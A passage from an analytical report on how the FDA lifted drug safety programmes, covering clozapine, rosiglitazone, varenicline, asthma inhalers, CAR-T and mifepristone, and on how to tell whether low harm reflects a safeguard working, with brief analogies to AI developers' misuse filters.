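In 1989 few psychiatrists had any experience of managing neutropenia. The manufacturers' surveys suggested that this had changed, with certified prescribers answering 86 per cent of questions about the risk correctly in 2017 and 93 per cent in 2024. But they had all passed a test on the subject to become certified, so their scores are weak evidence of what doctors outside the programme knew.

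FDA staff therefore looked for other places where a doctor might learn about the risk. Six of the nine schizophrenia guidelines they examined covered neutropenia, as did the electronic reference tools that doctors commonly use. The 300-question exam that trainee psychiatrists take each year had included two to four questions on clozapine. But in a published survey of 164 trainees, only 18 per cent felt very comfortable starting a patient on the drug. The FDA reasonably concluded that the gap in knowledge had narrowed, though that does not mean it had closed.

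In 2024, 97 per cent of the patients and carers surveyed knew that regular blood tests were required, but only 61 per cent knew the reason for them, which is that a fall in white cells could lead to serious infection and death.

### How often doctors tested

The answer to the third question depended heavily on which data the FDA used. Among patients whose doctors sent in the REMS form, more than 90 per cent had the recommended number of counts. Researchers at Brigham and the FDA found much less testing in insurance claims. Of 62,003 starts of clozapine, only 63 per cent had a blood count in the preceding month. In the first six months, when patients should have about four tests a month, the median was 2.1. Testing then came much closer to the schedule, and matched it in the second year.

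The claims data probably miss some tests, particularly in hospitals that bill for a whole stay. That could explain part of the shortfall, but perhaps not all of it. Awkwardly, the shortfall was also largest in the months when neutropenia is most common.

A second Sentinel study covered about 207,000 courses of treatment in three periods. Among people who had not taken clozapine for at least six months, the median number of tests per month in the early months of treatment fell from 3.8 in 2010–2015 to 3.5 in 2015–2019 and 3.1 in 2020–2023. In the wider group, the share with no recorded test in the first six months rose from 16 to 22 per cent.

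Enforcement also weakened in those years, so the trend could mean some doctors test less when nobody checks. But the last period included the pandemic, when the FDA told doctors they could skip tests for compelling reasons. The researchers could not separate the two effects or tell which doctors were taking part in the REMS. The FDA admitted that it did not know how the programme affected testing.

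The FDA had evidence that doctors kept testing, though imperfectly, through years of inconsistent enforcement, and its studies had found few deaths. But it could not show that doctors would test as often without the REMS.

### The cost of the programme, and the vote

The FDA also had to consider patients who were not getting clozapine. About 148,000 people received it from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control. In briefing slides, the patient group S&PAA (2023) described a family that had resorted to buying the drug in Mexico.

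It was hard to say how much of this the programme caused. The FDA defines the burden of a REMS as the effort it requires beyond good clinical care. That definition covers the forms and the refusals at the pharmacy but not the blood test itself, which many patients also dislike. Some doctors avoid clozapine because of its other side effects, which include seizures and inflammation of the heart.

The briefing document originally stated that full enforcement could delay or deny treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) withdrew that figure and reported that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through the programme's exceptions. The new figure is more reliable, but it counts patients who got the drug, and nobody knows how many would have gone without it under full enforcement.

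Brigham and the FDA sent a survey to 750 doctors who prescribed clozapine, and 196 replied. Despite the campaign against the programme, 68 per cent thought the advantages of the blood-test requirements outweighed the disadvantages, although about 60 per cent reported frequent delays because of them. The survey left out doctors who had given up on the drug or never tried it. According to Citeline's *Beyond The REMS*, members of the advisory committees and patient advocates made a similar complaint about the evidence as a whole, saying the FDA and the manufacturers should also have questioned doctors and patients who did not use clozapine.

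Two advisory committees met jointly on 19 November 2024 and heard 29 presentations from the public. They voted 14 to 1 that clozapine could be used safely without requiring doctors to document blood counts, and pharmacies to verify them, through the REMS. They also voted 14 to 1 that the REMS's compulsory education was unnecessary, as recorded in FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024).

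Most panel members expected doctors to continue testing, as they already did with other dangerous drugs that had no such programme. Several thought it acceptable that some patients would miss tests, because a doctor could weigh a missed test against the danger of leaving schizophrenia untreated. They were judging which harm was worse, and better data on testing would not have settled that. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, told Psychiatric News (2024) that she hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach".

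The member who voted to keep documentation wanted a simpler system for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is greatest, with an exception for patients who would otherwise go without treatment. The FDA's figures support this idea better than the lopsided vote suggests, because the early months had both the highest risk and the worst testing. But according to the briefing document, none of the other REMS requirements could be enforced without certified pharmacies to make the checks. Even a short programme would therefore have needed much of the system that had already failed twice. In the second vote, the dissenting member wanted to keep only the education.

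Other members worried about rural doctors and about nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the studies had not covered. One suggested adding support for monitoring to electronic medical records.

### What ended and what stayed

On 24 February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies or patients to take part in the REMS or to report blood counts before a pharmacy dispensed clozapine. It told the manufacturers to apply to remove the programme, and the removal took effect on 13 June. The FDA explained the decision to doctors and patients in a safety communication on 27 August (FDA, 2025).

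The FDA ended mandatory reporting of blood tests without declaring clozapine safer. It kept the boxed warning about severe neutropenia, added a new Medication Guide for patients, and still recommended blood tests on the same schedule: weekly for six months, every two weeks until the end of the first year, and monthly after that. A doctor who skips a test still goes against that advice, but the pharmacy no longer has to check the result.

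Regulators elsewhere have reduced the testing itself. The European Medicines Agency now permits annual tests after two years without neutropenia, according to Preusch and colleagues, and Japan reduced its requirements in 2021. Such decisions need evidence about the disease. For example, *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a national study, found only two cases of severe neutropenia in 11,361 patient-years beyond the second year of treatment. The American decision to end mandatory reporting also required knowing what doctors do when nobody checks whether they test, and the FDA's evidence was weakest on that question.

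Doctors have good reasons to protect their patients without being forced to. Similarly, if a developer stops requiring users to approve an AI agent's purchases, careful users may still check each order because they don't want to waste their money. But someone who wants help with a weapon has no such reason to hold back, so when a developer removes a misuse filter, no voluntary practice replaces it.

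### Objections, and the record since

The manufacturers had told the committees that participation was as high as ever, and that the programme gave doctors a way to document their compliance with the testing rules. But their figures on who took part could not show that taking part had made anyone more careful. *The adverse effects of clozapine on blood markers and electrocardiographic findings*, a small Greek study, later cautioned that clinicians must now set up sound monitoring themselves. Kuntz (2025) reported in *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* that S&PAA and an association of psychiatric pharmacists announced courses for prescribers within days of the programme's removal. The courses are voluntary, however, and the doctors who most need them may not enrol.

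The FDA expected the change to improve access. Preusch and colleagues provide some early evidence on this from the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, covering January 2024 to May 2026. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patient-months before March 2025 and 15.0 afterwards. The rate climbed steadily, with no sudden jump, and reached 26.5 by April 2026.

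But the average number of patients starting clozapine each month fell from 154 to 140. The rate rose because the number of eligible patients in the database fell by about a third, from roughly 157,000 to 103,000. If the patients no longer in the database were less likely to need clozapine, the rate could have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. The study also had no comparison group. It is weak evidence of better access, and it did not measure blood tests or neutropenia.

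Ending the reports also ended the registry that had collected patients' blood counts. Its data had been poor, and insurance claims still record many of the tests. The FDA could use those claims to repeat its Sentinel analysis for patients who started clozapine after February 2025 and compare the result with the earlier median of 3.1 tests a month.

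## Other drug safeguards that were lifted, and the grounds given

The FDA stopped requiring blood-test reports for clozapine while maintaining that the drug was still as dangerous. It has lifted other safeguards because new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than officials had feared. For the abortion drug mifepristone, the suspension of a rule during the pandemic let the agency see what happened without it. These grounds need different evidence. For instance, a trial can show that a drug is less dangerous than expected, but not that doctors will stay careful once a rule is lifted.

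### Rosiglitazone: an old trial, judged again

Rosiglitazone (brand name Avandia) lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague combined the results of 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on the drug. The review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the margin of error as 3 to 98 per cent. The FDA added a boxed warning.

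The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, already had a long trial under way, called RECORD. It had randomly assigned 4,447 patients to a pair of diabetes drugs that either did or did not include rosiglitazone. After an average of five and a half years, the two groups were almost equally likely to have died of or been hospitalised for cardiovascular disease. But doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, which could have influenced the events they reported. MDedge's *FDA: Rosiglitazone Can Remain on the Market* reported that in 2010 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency could not rely on the result. The FDA restricted the drug to patients who were already taking it or whose blood sugar other medicines had failed to control. It also told GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent review of RECORD.

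The company hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how a computer program searched the original data for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, while staff read the case reports for any the program had missed. Doctors then judged 2,210 possible events without knowing which drug the patient had taken. In the paper's results, a hazard ratio above 1 means that an event was more common on rosiglitazone.

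| Outcome | Patients on rosiglitazone | Patients on the other drugs | Hazard ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 181 | 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 68 | 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 50 | 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 139 | 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

These ratios were close to the original ones, so biased classification had probably not hidden a large danger. But the review could not settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The range for heart attacks ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 59 per cent increase, and the 43 per cent increase that had first caused concern was well within it. Reviewing the same patients again could correct errors in the count, but the trial was too small to give a narrower range.

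The review also could not recover facts that nobody had written down. The Duke doctors thought they had enough information to classify fewer than half of the deaths by current standards. Nissen objected that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied the files, and he doubted that any review of an unblinded trial could confirm the drug's safety, according to NEJM (2013). His objection was fair about missing events, though the wide search made it less likely that recorded events had been overlooked.

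According to Drug Topics' *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*, 20 of the FDA's 26 advisers voted in June 2013 to loosen or end the restrictions on Avandia, five voted to keep them, and one voted to take the drug off the market. The FDA announced on 25 November that it would lift the limits on prescribing and dispensing. Woodcock said the agency's "level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA acknowledged in its alert, reproduced in *Rosiglitazone-containing diabetes medicines*, that some scientific uncertainty remained.

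The FDA ended the programme in stages. It first dropped the enrolment of doctors, pharmacies and patients but had the manufacturers train doctors on the current evidence about heart risks. Its leaders chose this course even though a poll of staff reviewers had favoured ending the programme, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner*. The FDA ended the REMS on 16 December 2015, explaining that the manufacturers had provided the training and that continued monitoring had turned up no relevant new safety information (FDA, 2015).

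*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) drew on individual patient records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. The odds of heart attack, heart failure or death were 33 per cent higher on rosiglitazone. Only heart failure showed a clear increase on its own, and the label had carried a warning about that for years. The estimated odds of heart attack were 17 per cent higher, but the range of uncertainty included no increase. These results don't prove that the FDA was wrong in 2013. But in 26 of the 29 trials where the researchers could compare patient records with the company's summaries, the records contained more heart attacks, which is a good reason for a reviewer to insist on the records.

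### Varenicline: a refusal, then a better trial

In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline (Chantix), a stop-smoking drug, after reports of hostility, depression and suicidal thoughts. At the same time it ordered the makers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a large trial. The FDA refused for some time to lift the warning on varenicline.

Reassuring evidence was available before the trial finished. In five earlier randomised trials with 1,907 patients in all, suicidal thoughts and behaviour were no more common on varenicline than on a placebo. Four observational studies, each with between 10,000 and 30,000 varenicline users, found no increase in serious psychiatric events compared with other treatments. When the FDA's advisers considered this evidence in October 2014, eleven voted to keep the warning until the trial was complete, according to Bloomberg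 Law's *FDA Advisory Panel Votes Against Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label* (2014). Six others voted to change its wording and one to remove it, according to BioCentury's *Chantix varenicline regulatory update* (2014).

The FDA kept the warning, explaining that publicity about side effects might have changed who took the drug (FDA, 2015). Doctors seemed to be giving varenicline to healthier patients and nicotine replacement to those with a history of mental illness, so the warning may have helped make varenicline look safer than it was. The studies also mainly measured hospital treatment and self-harm, so they could have missed many of the changes in mood and behaviour that patients had reported.

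The trial the FDA was waiting for, known as EAGLES, avoided this problem by assigning treatments at random. In 16 countries, 8,058 smokers received varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and were then followed for 12 more. Neither the smokers nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. About half the smokers had a stable psychiatric disorder. The investigators recruited them deliberately because the FDA was most worried about people with such disorders.

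Among smokers with no psychiatric diagnosis, 3.1 per cent of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric side effect, against 4.1 per cent of those on placebo. Among smokers with a diagnosis, the figures were 12.2 and 9.5 per cent. Each group had only about a thousand people, so the true difference for smokers with a diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five percentage points.

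FDA (2016) concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected, that most of the side effects had no serious consequences, and that the drug's benefits outweighed them. Among smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis, 18 per cent of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from the ninth week to the end of the trial, against 8 per cent on placebo. For every 100 such smokers treated, about ten more quit than on placebo, and perhaps three more had a psychiatric side effect, usually a temporary one.

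In September 2016, ten FDA advisers voted to remove Chantix's boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, The Hospitalist reported. Citeline's *Chantix's Boxed Warning* reported that some had reservations about the data, and Pink Sheet's *Removing Pfizer's Chantix Boxed Warning A One-Off, Committee Says* described their worry about setting a precedent. The FDA removed the boxed warning on 16 December but kept a less prominent warning on the label, with the trial results added. Patients still received a Medication Guide with each prescription.

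During the wait, a warning that overstated the danger probably put off some smokers who might have quit. Waiting was still defensible, because the trial was already running and the FDA expected results within a year. If no trial had been planned, the same refusal could have kept the warning in place indefinitely.

### Asthma inhalers: lifting a warning from one version

Long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways. Their boxed warning about asthma-related deaths was based in large part on a trial called SMART, in which 13 of about 13,000 patients on the LABA salmeterol died of asthma, compared with three of a similar number on placebo. Many of the patients were not using an inhaled steroid, which treats the inflammation underlying asthma, so a LABA could ease their breathing while the disease got worse. The danger might therefore have come from using a LABA alone,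 and an inhaler combining it with a steroid might not carry the same risk.

In 2011 the FDA ordered the manufacturers to run trials comparing a combined inhaler with a steroid alone. They ran four, each lasting 26 weeks, with 41,297 patients in all. The trials were randomised and double-blind, according to HCPLive's *FDA removes boxed warning for ICS/LABA asthma therapies*. FDA (2017) found no significant increase in serious asthma outcomes with the combination. Results for African American patients were consistent with the rest. This mattered because SMART had suggested that they might be at greater risk, as Lim noted in *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)*.

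*Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists* (Busse et al., 2018) pooled the three trials in adults and adolescents, which compared a long-acting β2-agonist combined with a steroid against the steroid alone. Of about 18,000 patients in each group, 119 on the combination were admitted to hospital, needed a breathing tube or died because of asthma, against 108 on the steroid alone. Asthma attacks were less common on the combination, at 9.8 per cent against 11.7 per cent. Two patients died of asthma, both on the combination. That is too few to support any conclusion, so even trials of this size only partly answered the original concern about deaths. The FDA accepted the broader measure of harm, on which the evidence was much stronger.

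In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning only from inhalers that combine a long-acting beta-agonist (LABA) with a steroid. Inhalers containing a LABA alone kept the boxed warning, and the combined inhalers kept a lesser warning about using a LABA without a steroid, according to OINDPnews' *FDA okays removal of boxed warning from labels for ICS/LABA inhalers* (2017). The trials had tested the combination, and the FDA did not extend their results to anything else.

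### CAR-T therapies: precautions that became routine

When the FDA lifted safeguards on CAR-T therapies, it relied on doctors' experience instead of a new estimate of the risk. These treatments for blood cancers use a patient's own immune cells, which are removed, altered to attack the cancer and put back. They can damage the nervous system and trigger cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system. The FDA approved the first one in 2017 with a REMS that required hospitals giving the treatment to keep tocilizumab, a drug for cytokine release syndrome, immediately available on site.

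On 26 June 2025 the FDA ended the programmes for the six approved CAR-T therapies of this type. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) reports that the agency cited cancer specialists' experience and guidelines for managing both reactions, and wanted to reduce the burden on hospitals and improve access. Two years earlier, the field's professional society had convened more than 70 clinicians, regulators, accreditors and manufacturers to consider whether existing practice already served the programmes' purpose, according to ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025).

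Much of this support came from people who would be spared the paperwork, and the FDA published far less evidence about what hospitals did than it had for clozapine. The argument is still more convincing for CAR-T. Any psychiatrist can prescribe clozapine, whereas CAR-T patients go to a limited number of specialised hospitals where outside accreditors inspect the work. Hospital staff also have to respond when a patient falls ill with cytokine release syndrome in front of them, while a missed blood test for a clozapine patient may go unnoticed.

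The FDA also shortened two restrictions on the labels. Patients are now told to stay near the treatment centre for two weeks instead of four, and not to drive for two weeks instead of eight. The boxed warnings remained. AJMC (2025) reported that manufacturers must also continue to study patients' long-term safety, including new cancers, for 15 years after treatment. It made sense to keep this follow-up after lifting the hospital rules, because experience with immediate reactions could not rule out cancers that take a decade to appear.

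The FDA has ended some simpler programmes on similar grounds. Pink Sheet reports that the agency has released companies from REMS that consisted of telling doctors about a risk, where the communication plans had met their goals or been completed.

### Mifepristone: a suspension treated as a test

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, ends an early pregnancy. After approving it in 2000, the FDA required patients to collect it in person from a clinic, hospital or doctor's office. Supporters of the rule argue that a visit gives the prescriber a chance to date the pregnancy and check that it is not ectopic, meaning outside the womb. An ectopic pregnancy can be fatal, and the drug does not end it. Critics reply that the rule covered only where a patient received the pill and did not require anyone to examine her.

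In July 2020 a federal court in Maryland barred the FDA from enforcing the rule during the COVID-19 public health emergency. The Supreme Court restored it in January 2021. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that he voted to do so because judges should defer to officials on how to respond to the pandemic. He did not assess whether the rule made patients safer. In April 2021 the FDA, under a new administration, announced that it would stop enforcing the rule for the rest of the emergency. It decided to drop the rule permanently that December, and in January 2023 it approved a revised REMS that lets certified pharmacies dispense the drug, including by mail.

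A suspension like this can be informative because the patients did not cause it. Doctors had not chosen the women at lowest risk to receive pills by post, as they may have chosen the healthiest smokers for varenicline. The FDA examined side-effect reports, data from the manufacturers and published studies, and found no apparent difference in side effects between periods when it enforced the rule and periods when it did not.

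One of the larger studies came from Britain, which had made a similar change. Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no-test medical abortion provided via telemedicine*, compared 22,158 abortions before the change with 29,984 after it. Treatment succeeded in 98.2 per cent of cases before and 98.8 per cent after, and serious complications occurred in 0.04 per cent before and 0.02 per cent after. But the clinics still brought in patients whose stage of pregnancy was uncertain or who seemed at risk of an ectopic pregnancy. The study is therefore good evidence for requiring visits only from patients who need them, but weaker evidence for removing screening altogether.

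The FDA had helped create a gap in the American evidence in 2016, when it stopped requiring prescribers to report serious complications unless the patient died. Manufacturers still had to pass on the reports they received, but a complication that nobody reported to them would not appear in the FDA's count. The agency also acknowledged that the studies of dispensing by post were not adequate on their own to establish safety, and some had found more emergency visits. It argued that the studies were consistent with its other evidence and with two decades of experience of the drug.

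In August 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for doctors who had challenged these decisions. It held that the FDA had probably acted unlawfully by relying on side-effect reports after cutting back the requirement to file them. The FDA replied that more than 15 years of reporting had established the drug's safety, and that mifepristone was now subject to the same reporting rules as most medicines. This is a reasonable argument that the drug was safe under the old rules, but a poor one that the new rules made no difference, because the agency most needed a reliable count of side effects after the rules changed.

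### Several changes judged one at a time

The Fifth Circuit also criticised how the FDA had loosened the programme in 2016. The agency had extended the drug's approved use from seven to ten weeks of pregnancy, cut the number of required visits from three to one and allowed health workers other than doctors to prescribe it. The court said the FDA had studies supporting the individual changes but none that examined them all together, and had not adequately considered their combined effect.

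This can matter a great deal when two safeguards catch the same problem. Suppose two independent checks each catch 90 of every 100 dangerous cases, so that together they miss one. If either check is removed, the other misses ten, so a study of each removal would find nine extra missed cases. Removing both would let all 100 cases through, which is 99 extra, but adding the two study results would predict only 18.

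The FDA replied that it had treated the changes as interrelated and that many of its studies had tested several of them at once. It also argued that no law required a single study that matched the new conditions exactly. It was right that a general requirement of this kind would be impractical, because a programme with six elements can be altered in dozens of combinations. But the objection is a serious one when the measures being relaxed protect against the same harm. Fewer visits and later use could both make a complication more likely to go untreated, whereas a new telephone number for the manufacturer would not affect that risk. A similar concern would apply to an AI developer that loosened its misuse filter and its identity checks in the same month, since both might be stopping the same person.

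### The courts, and the FDA's new review

The 2023 ruling never took effect, because the Supreme Court had already put the district court's order on hold during the appeals. In June 2024, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the justices unanimously held that the doctors who sued lacked standing, because they did not prescribe or use mifepristone and the FDA's decisions did not require them to do anything. The Court did not decide whether the Fifth Circuit's criticisms of the FDA's evidence were right.

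Louisiana, which bans most abortions, has since brought its own case against the 2023 change. A co-plaintiff, Rosalie Markezich, alleges that her boyfriend obtained the pills by post and coerced her into taking them. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, filed a brief supporting both. Complication rates would not reveal such coercion, because a woman forced to take the drug may have no medical complication. A study of bleeding and infection would also miss any protection that in-person visits provide by letting staff speak to the patient alone. Markezich's allegation does not establish how often coercion happens, or whether collecting the pill in person would prevent much of it.

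The case reached the Supreme Court in May 2026. KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) describes it as part of a growing conflict between states that protect abortion and states that ban it. The case then returned to the Fifth Circuit, to be heard by different judges (Law360, *Same Circuit, New Panel For 5th Circ. Abortion Pill Clash*). The FDA and the manufacturers argued that restoring the rule would disrupt the agency's review of the drug and "threaten chaos" (Law360, *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*). At the hearing on 9 September, the judges pressed Louisiana on whether it could legally blame the FDA for pills that other people mailed into the state (Mckendry, *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit*, 2026).

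The FDA expects to finish its safety review of mifepristone by March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*. State attorneys general had pressed for the review. It can still be useful despite that political pressure, just as the earlier evidence was not made wrong by the change of administration in 2021. But the FDA will have to rely on the data it has collected since 2016, including its more limited reports of non-fatal complications.

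### The cases compared

| Ground | Safeguard lifted | Main evidence | What remained | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk smaller than feared | Rosiglitazone: prescribing limits (2013), whole REMS (2015) | Independent review of a trial with 4,447 patients | Training for doctors until 2015; heart failure warning | FDA monitoring, with no relevant new findings by 2015 |
| Risk smaller than feared | Varenicline: boxed warning (2016) | New randomised trial with 8,058 smokers | Lesser warning; Medication Guide | Voluntary reports of side effects |
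| Risk smaller than feared for one version | Combined asthma inhalers: boxed warning (2017) | Four randomised trials with 41,297 patients | Boxed warning on LABA-only inhalers; lesser warning on combined ones | Ordinary reports of side effects |
| Precaution now routine | CAR-T therapies: REMS (2025) | Hospitals' experience and specialist guidelines | Boxed warnings; two-week limits on travel and driving | Safety studies lasting 15 years |
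| Suspension without apparent harm | Mifepristone: in-person dispensing (2021–2023) | Side-effect reports from periods with and without the rule; published studies | Certified prescribers and pharmacies; signed patient agreement | Prescribers report deaths; FDA review due by March 2027 |

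## How to tell whether safety depends on the safeguard

The FDA found few deaths among clozapine patients, but doctors were testing most of those patients' blood. A low number of harms can mean the danger is small or the safeguard works, so anyone who wants to relax a safeguard needs other evidence to tell which.

### One count, two explanations

A short formula describes the problem:

H = A(1 − e)

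A developer can't tell how much harm would occur without a safeguard from the harm that occurs with it on, unless the developer also knows what share of harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose a developer knows of 10 serious frauds a year that people commit with its system. That record is equally consistent with a useless safeguard and with one that prevents 99 per cent of frauds. In the first case, there would still be 10 frauds a year after the developer removed the safeguard. In the second, there would be 1,000.

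The developer therefore needs separate evidence about A or e, and for a good safeguard that evidence has to be very precise.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Frauds a year with the safeguard (H) | Frauds a year without it (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 10,000 |

If 10 frauds occur with the safeguard in place, and tests put e, the share of harm it blocks, somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, the developer's forecast without the safeguard ranges from 100 frauds to 1,000. Small changes to a good safeguard matter for the same reason. Lowering e from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the share of harm that gets through, so 10 frauds become 30, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.48 adds less than one fraud to the 10.

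Deterrence makes it harder to measure e, the share of harm a safeguard prevents, because some people never try to misuse a system that they expect to refuse. Suppose tests show that a filter stops 90 per cent of attempted frauds, and 10 a year still succeed. Without the filter there would be 100 a year if the same people kept trying. But if word got round that the filter had gone and three times as many people tried, there would be 300. In that case the filter had been preventing about 97 per cent of the harm, some of it through deterrence, which tests of the filter can't measure.

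H can be wrong too. FDA's *REMS Assessment* (2019), draft guidance for drug companies, warns that when a programme makes doctors promise to report side effects, the number of reports may rise even if patients are no worse off, an effect it calls "stimulated reporting". Ending the programme could make reports fall even if patients are no better off. Similarly, an AI developer that removes a classifier may lose the alerts that helped its staff find misuse, so its count of incidents could fall while misuse goes up.

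### Whether drug programmes reduce harm

Little public evidence shows whether REMS programmes make patients safer. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a 2013 report by the inspector general of the US health department, concluded that the FDA could not tell whether they do. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)* (Boudes, 2017) reviewed 42 programmes with ETASU, the strictest REMS elements. It found no public data that established whether the programmes improved safety, and only five relevant studies in the medical literature. Companies or the FDA may have had unpublished results, so the review is stronger evidence that the programmes were unproven than that they failed.

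One of the five studies shows how easily the two explanations get confused. The maker of lenalidomide, a cancer drug that can harm a fetus, had received no reports of pregnancies and concluded that its safety programme was effective. But Boudes points out that multiple myeloma, a main use of the drug, is very rare in women young enough to have children. The absence of reports could mean that the programme worked or that there were few pregnancies to prevent.

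*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) summarises newer studies, which have had mixed results. Opioid overdoses among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, became less common after a REMS for long-acting opioids began, but many other efforts against overdoses were under way at the time. For fast-acting fentanyl, which is meant only for patients already used to opioids, one study found that the share of prescriptions going to other patients fell. Another found that five years into the programme, only 35 to 55 per cent of patients were already used to opioids. These findings can both be true, since prescribing can improve and still be poor. A programme for two anaemia drugs did not detectably change how often doctors started patients on them against the evidence.

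Researchers have also compared versions of the programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. In 2006 the FDA introduced a stricter version, called iPLEDGE. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) covers 9,912 courses of treatment in California before and after the change. Pregnancies during treatment fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, but there were only 29 pregnancies, so the result is compatible with anything from a 64 per cent reduction in risk to a 61 per cent increase. The study also compared one programme with another, so it could estimate only what the stricter rules added, and the programme as a whole might prevent a great deal of harm even if those rules prevent none.

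Canada offers a rough comparison because its programme is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a paper on media coverage of Canadian drug research, reports between 186 and 367 pregnancies in 102,308 courses of isotretinoin (1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000), depending on the definition. The iPLEDGE figure falls within that range. Compulsion may therefore add little to advice and consent forms, although the two countries' patients and health systems differ in other ways.

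A safeguard can reduce harm by keeping people away from a useful product, so a fall in the number of harms alone does not show that the product has become safer. Reports of pregnancies among patients taking isotretinoin declined in later years, but a dermatologist quoted in The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists 'at unacceptable levels'* noted that doctors had also prescribed the drug to fewer women of childbearing age.

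### Measures of process and measures of outcome

Process measures record whether people carry out a programme, for instance how many doctors finish the training. Companies find these much easier to collect than outcome measures, which record whether anyone gets hurt. In *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020) classed 58 per cent of the 540 measures in 18 REMS assessment plans as measures of implementation and operations, such as the date a website went live, and only about 5 per cent as measures of health outcomes.

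The FDA had acknowledged this emphasis in 2013. Its *Background Materials REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting* explains that the harms are often rare and that figures from before the programme are usually unavailable, since many drugs already had a REMS when they went on sale. Advisory meetings and news coverage may also change doctors' behaviour at the same time. The agency asked the public what evidence it should need before ending a REMS.

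Compliance with a safeguard can improve without improving the outcome. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, began recording a pregnancy test with every supply of isotretinoin, and testing rates improved. But *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2006) found that 0.21 per cent of patients became pregnant during treatment before the change and 0.23 per cent after it. The most common reason was that patients had not used two methods of contraception, which a pregnancy test does not correct.

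Knowledge can also fade. Boudes describes a course for opioid prescribers that raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 84 per cent. Two months later, a smaller group from the course scored 69 per cent. A company that tested doctors only on the day of the course would have reported a much larger gain.

Process measures can still help rule out a safeguard as the reason harm is low. If hardly anybody follows a rule and harm stays low, the rule is probably not what keeps people safe. But high compliance does not show that safety depends on a rule, because a rule that everyone follows may still achieve nothing. For an AI system, the number of requests a classifier blocks is a process measure. If a developer announces that its classifier has blocked a million requests, that figure does not show how many of them would have led to harm.

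### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, a safeguard changes for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how risky those people are. The pandemic suspension of the in-person rule for mifepristone came close to this. The FDA created another natural experiment in March 2011 with ambrisentan and bosentan, two drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs that had both required monthly liver tests. When new data showed that ambrisentan was much safer for the liver, the agency dropped the test requirement and the boxed warning about liver damage for ambrisentan but kept both for bosentan.

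Feldman, Mahesri and colleagues (2024), in *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement*, used insurance claims to study what happened when the requirement was lifted for ambrisentan but not for bosentan. They measured how far later figures for each drug departed from its projected earlier trend. For ambrisentan, the share of patients who had a liver test before starting treatment dropped by 13 percentage points, and the share tested before their first refill dropped by 26. Testing for bosentan did not drop significantly at that point, so a general decline in testing is an unlikely explanation. Prescriptions for ambrisentan also rose, so lifting a safeguard can increase the number of people exposed to a risk as well as the risk to each of them.

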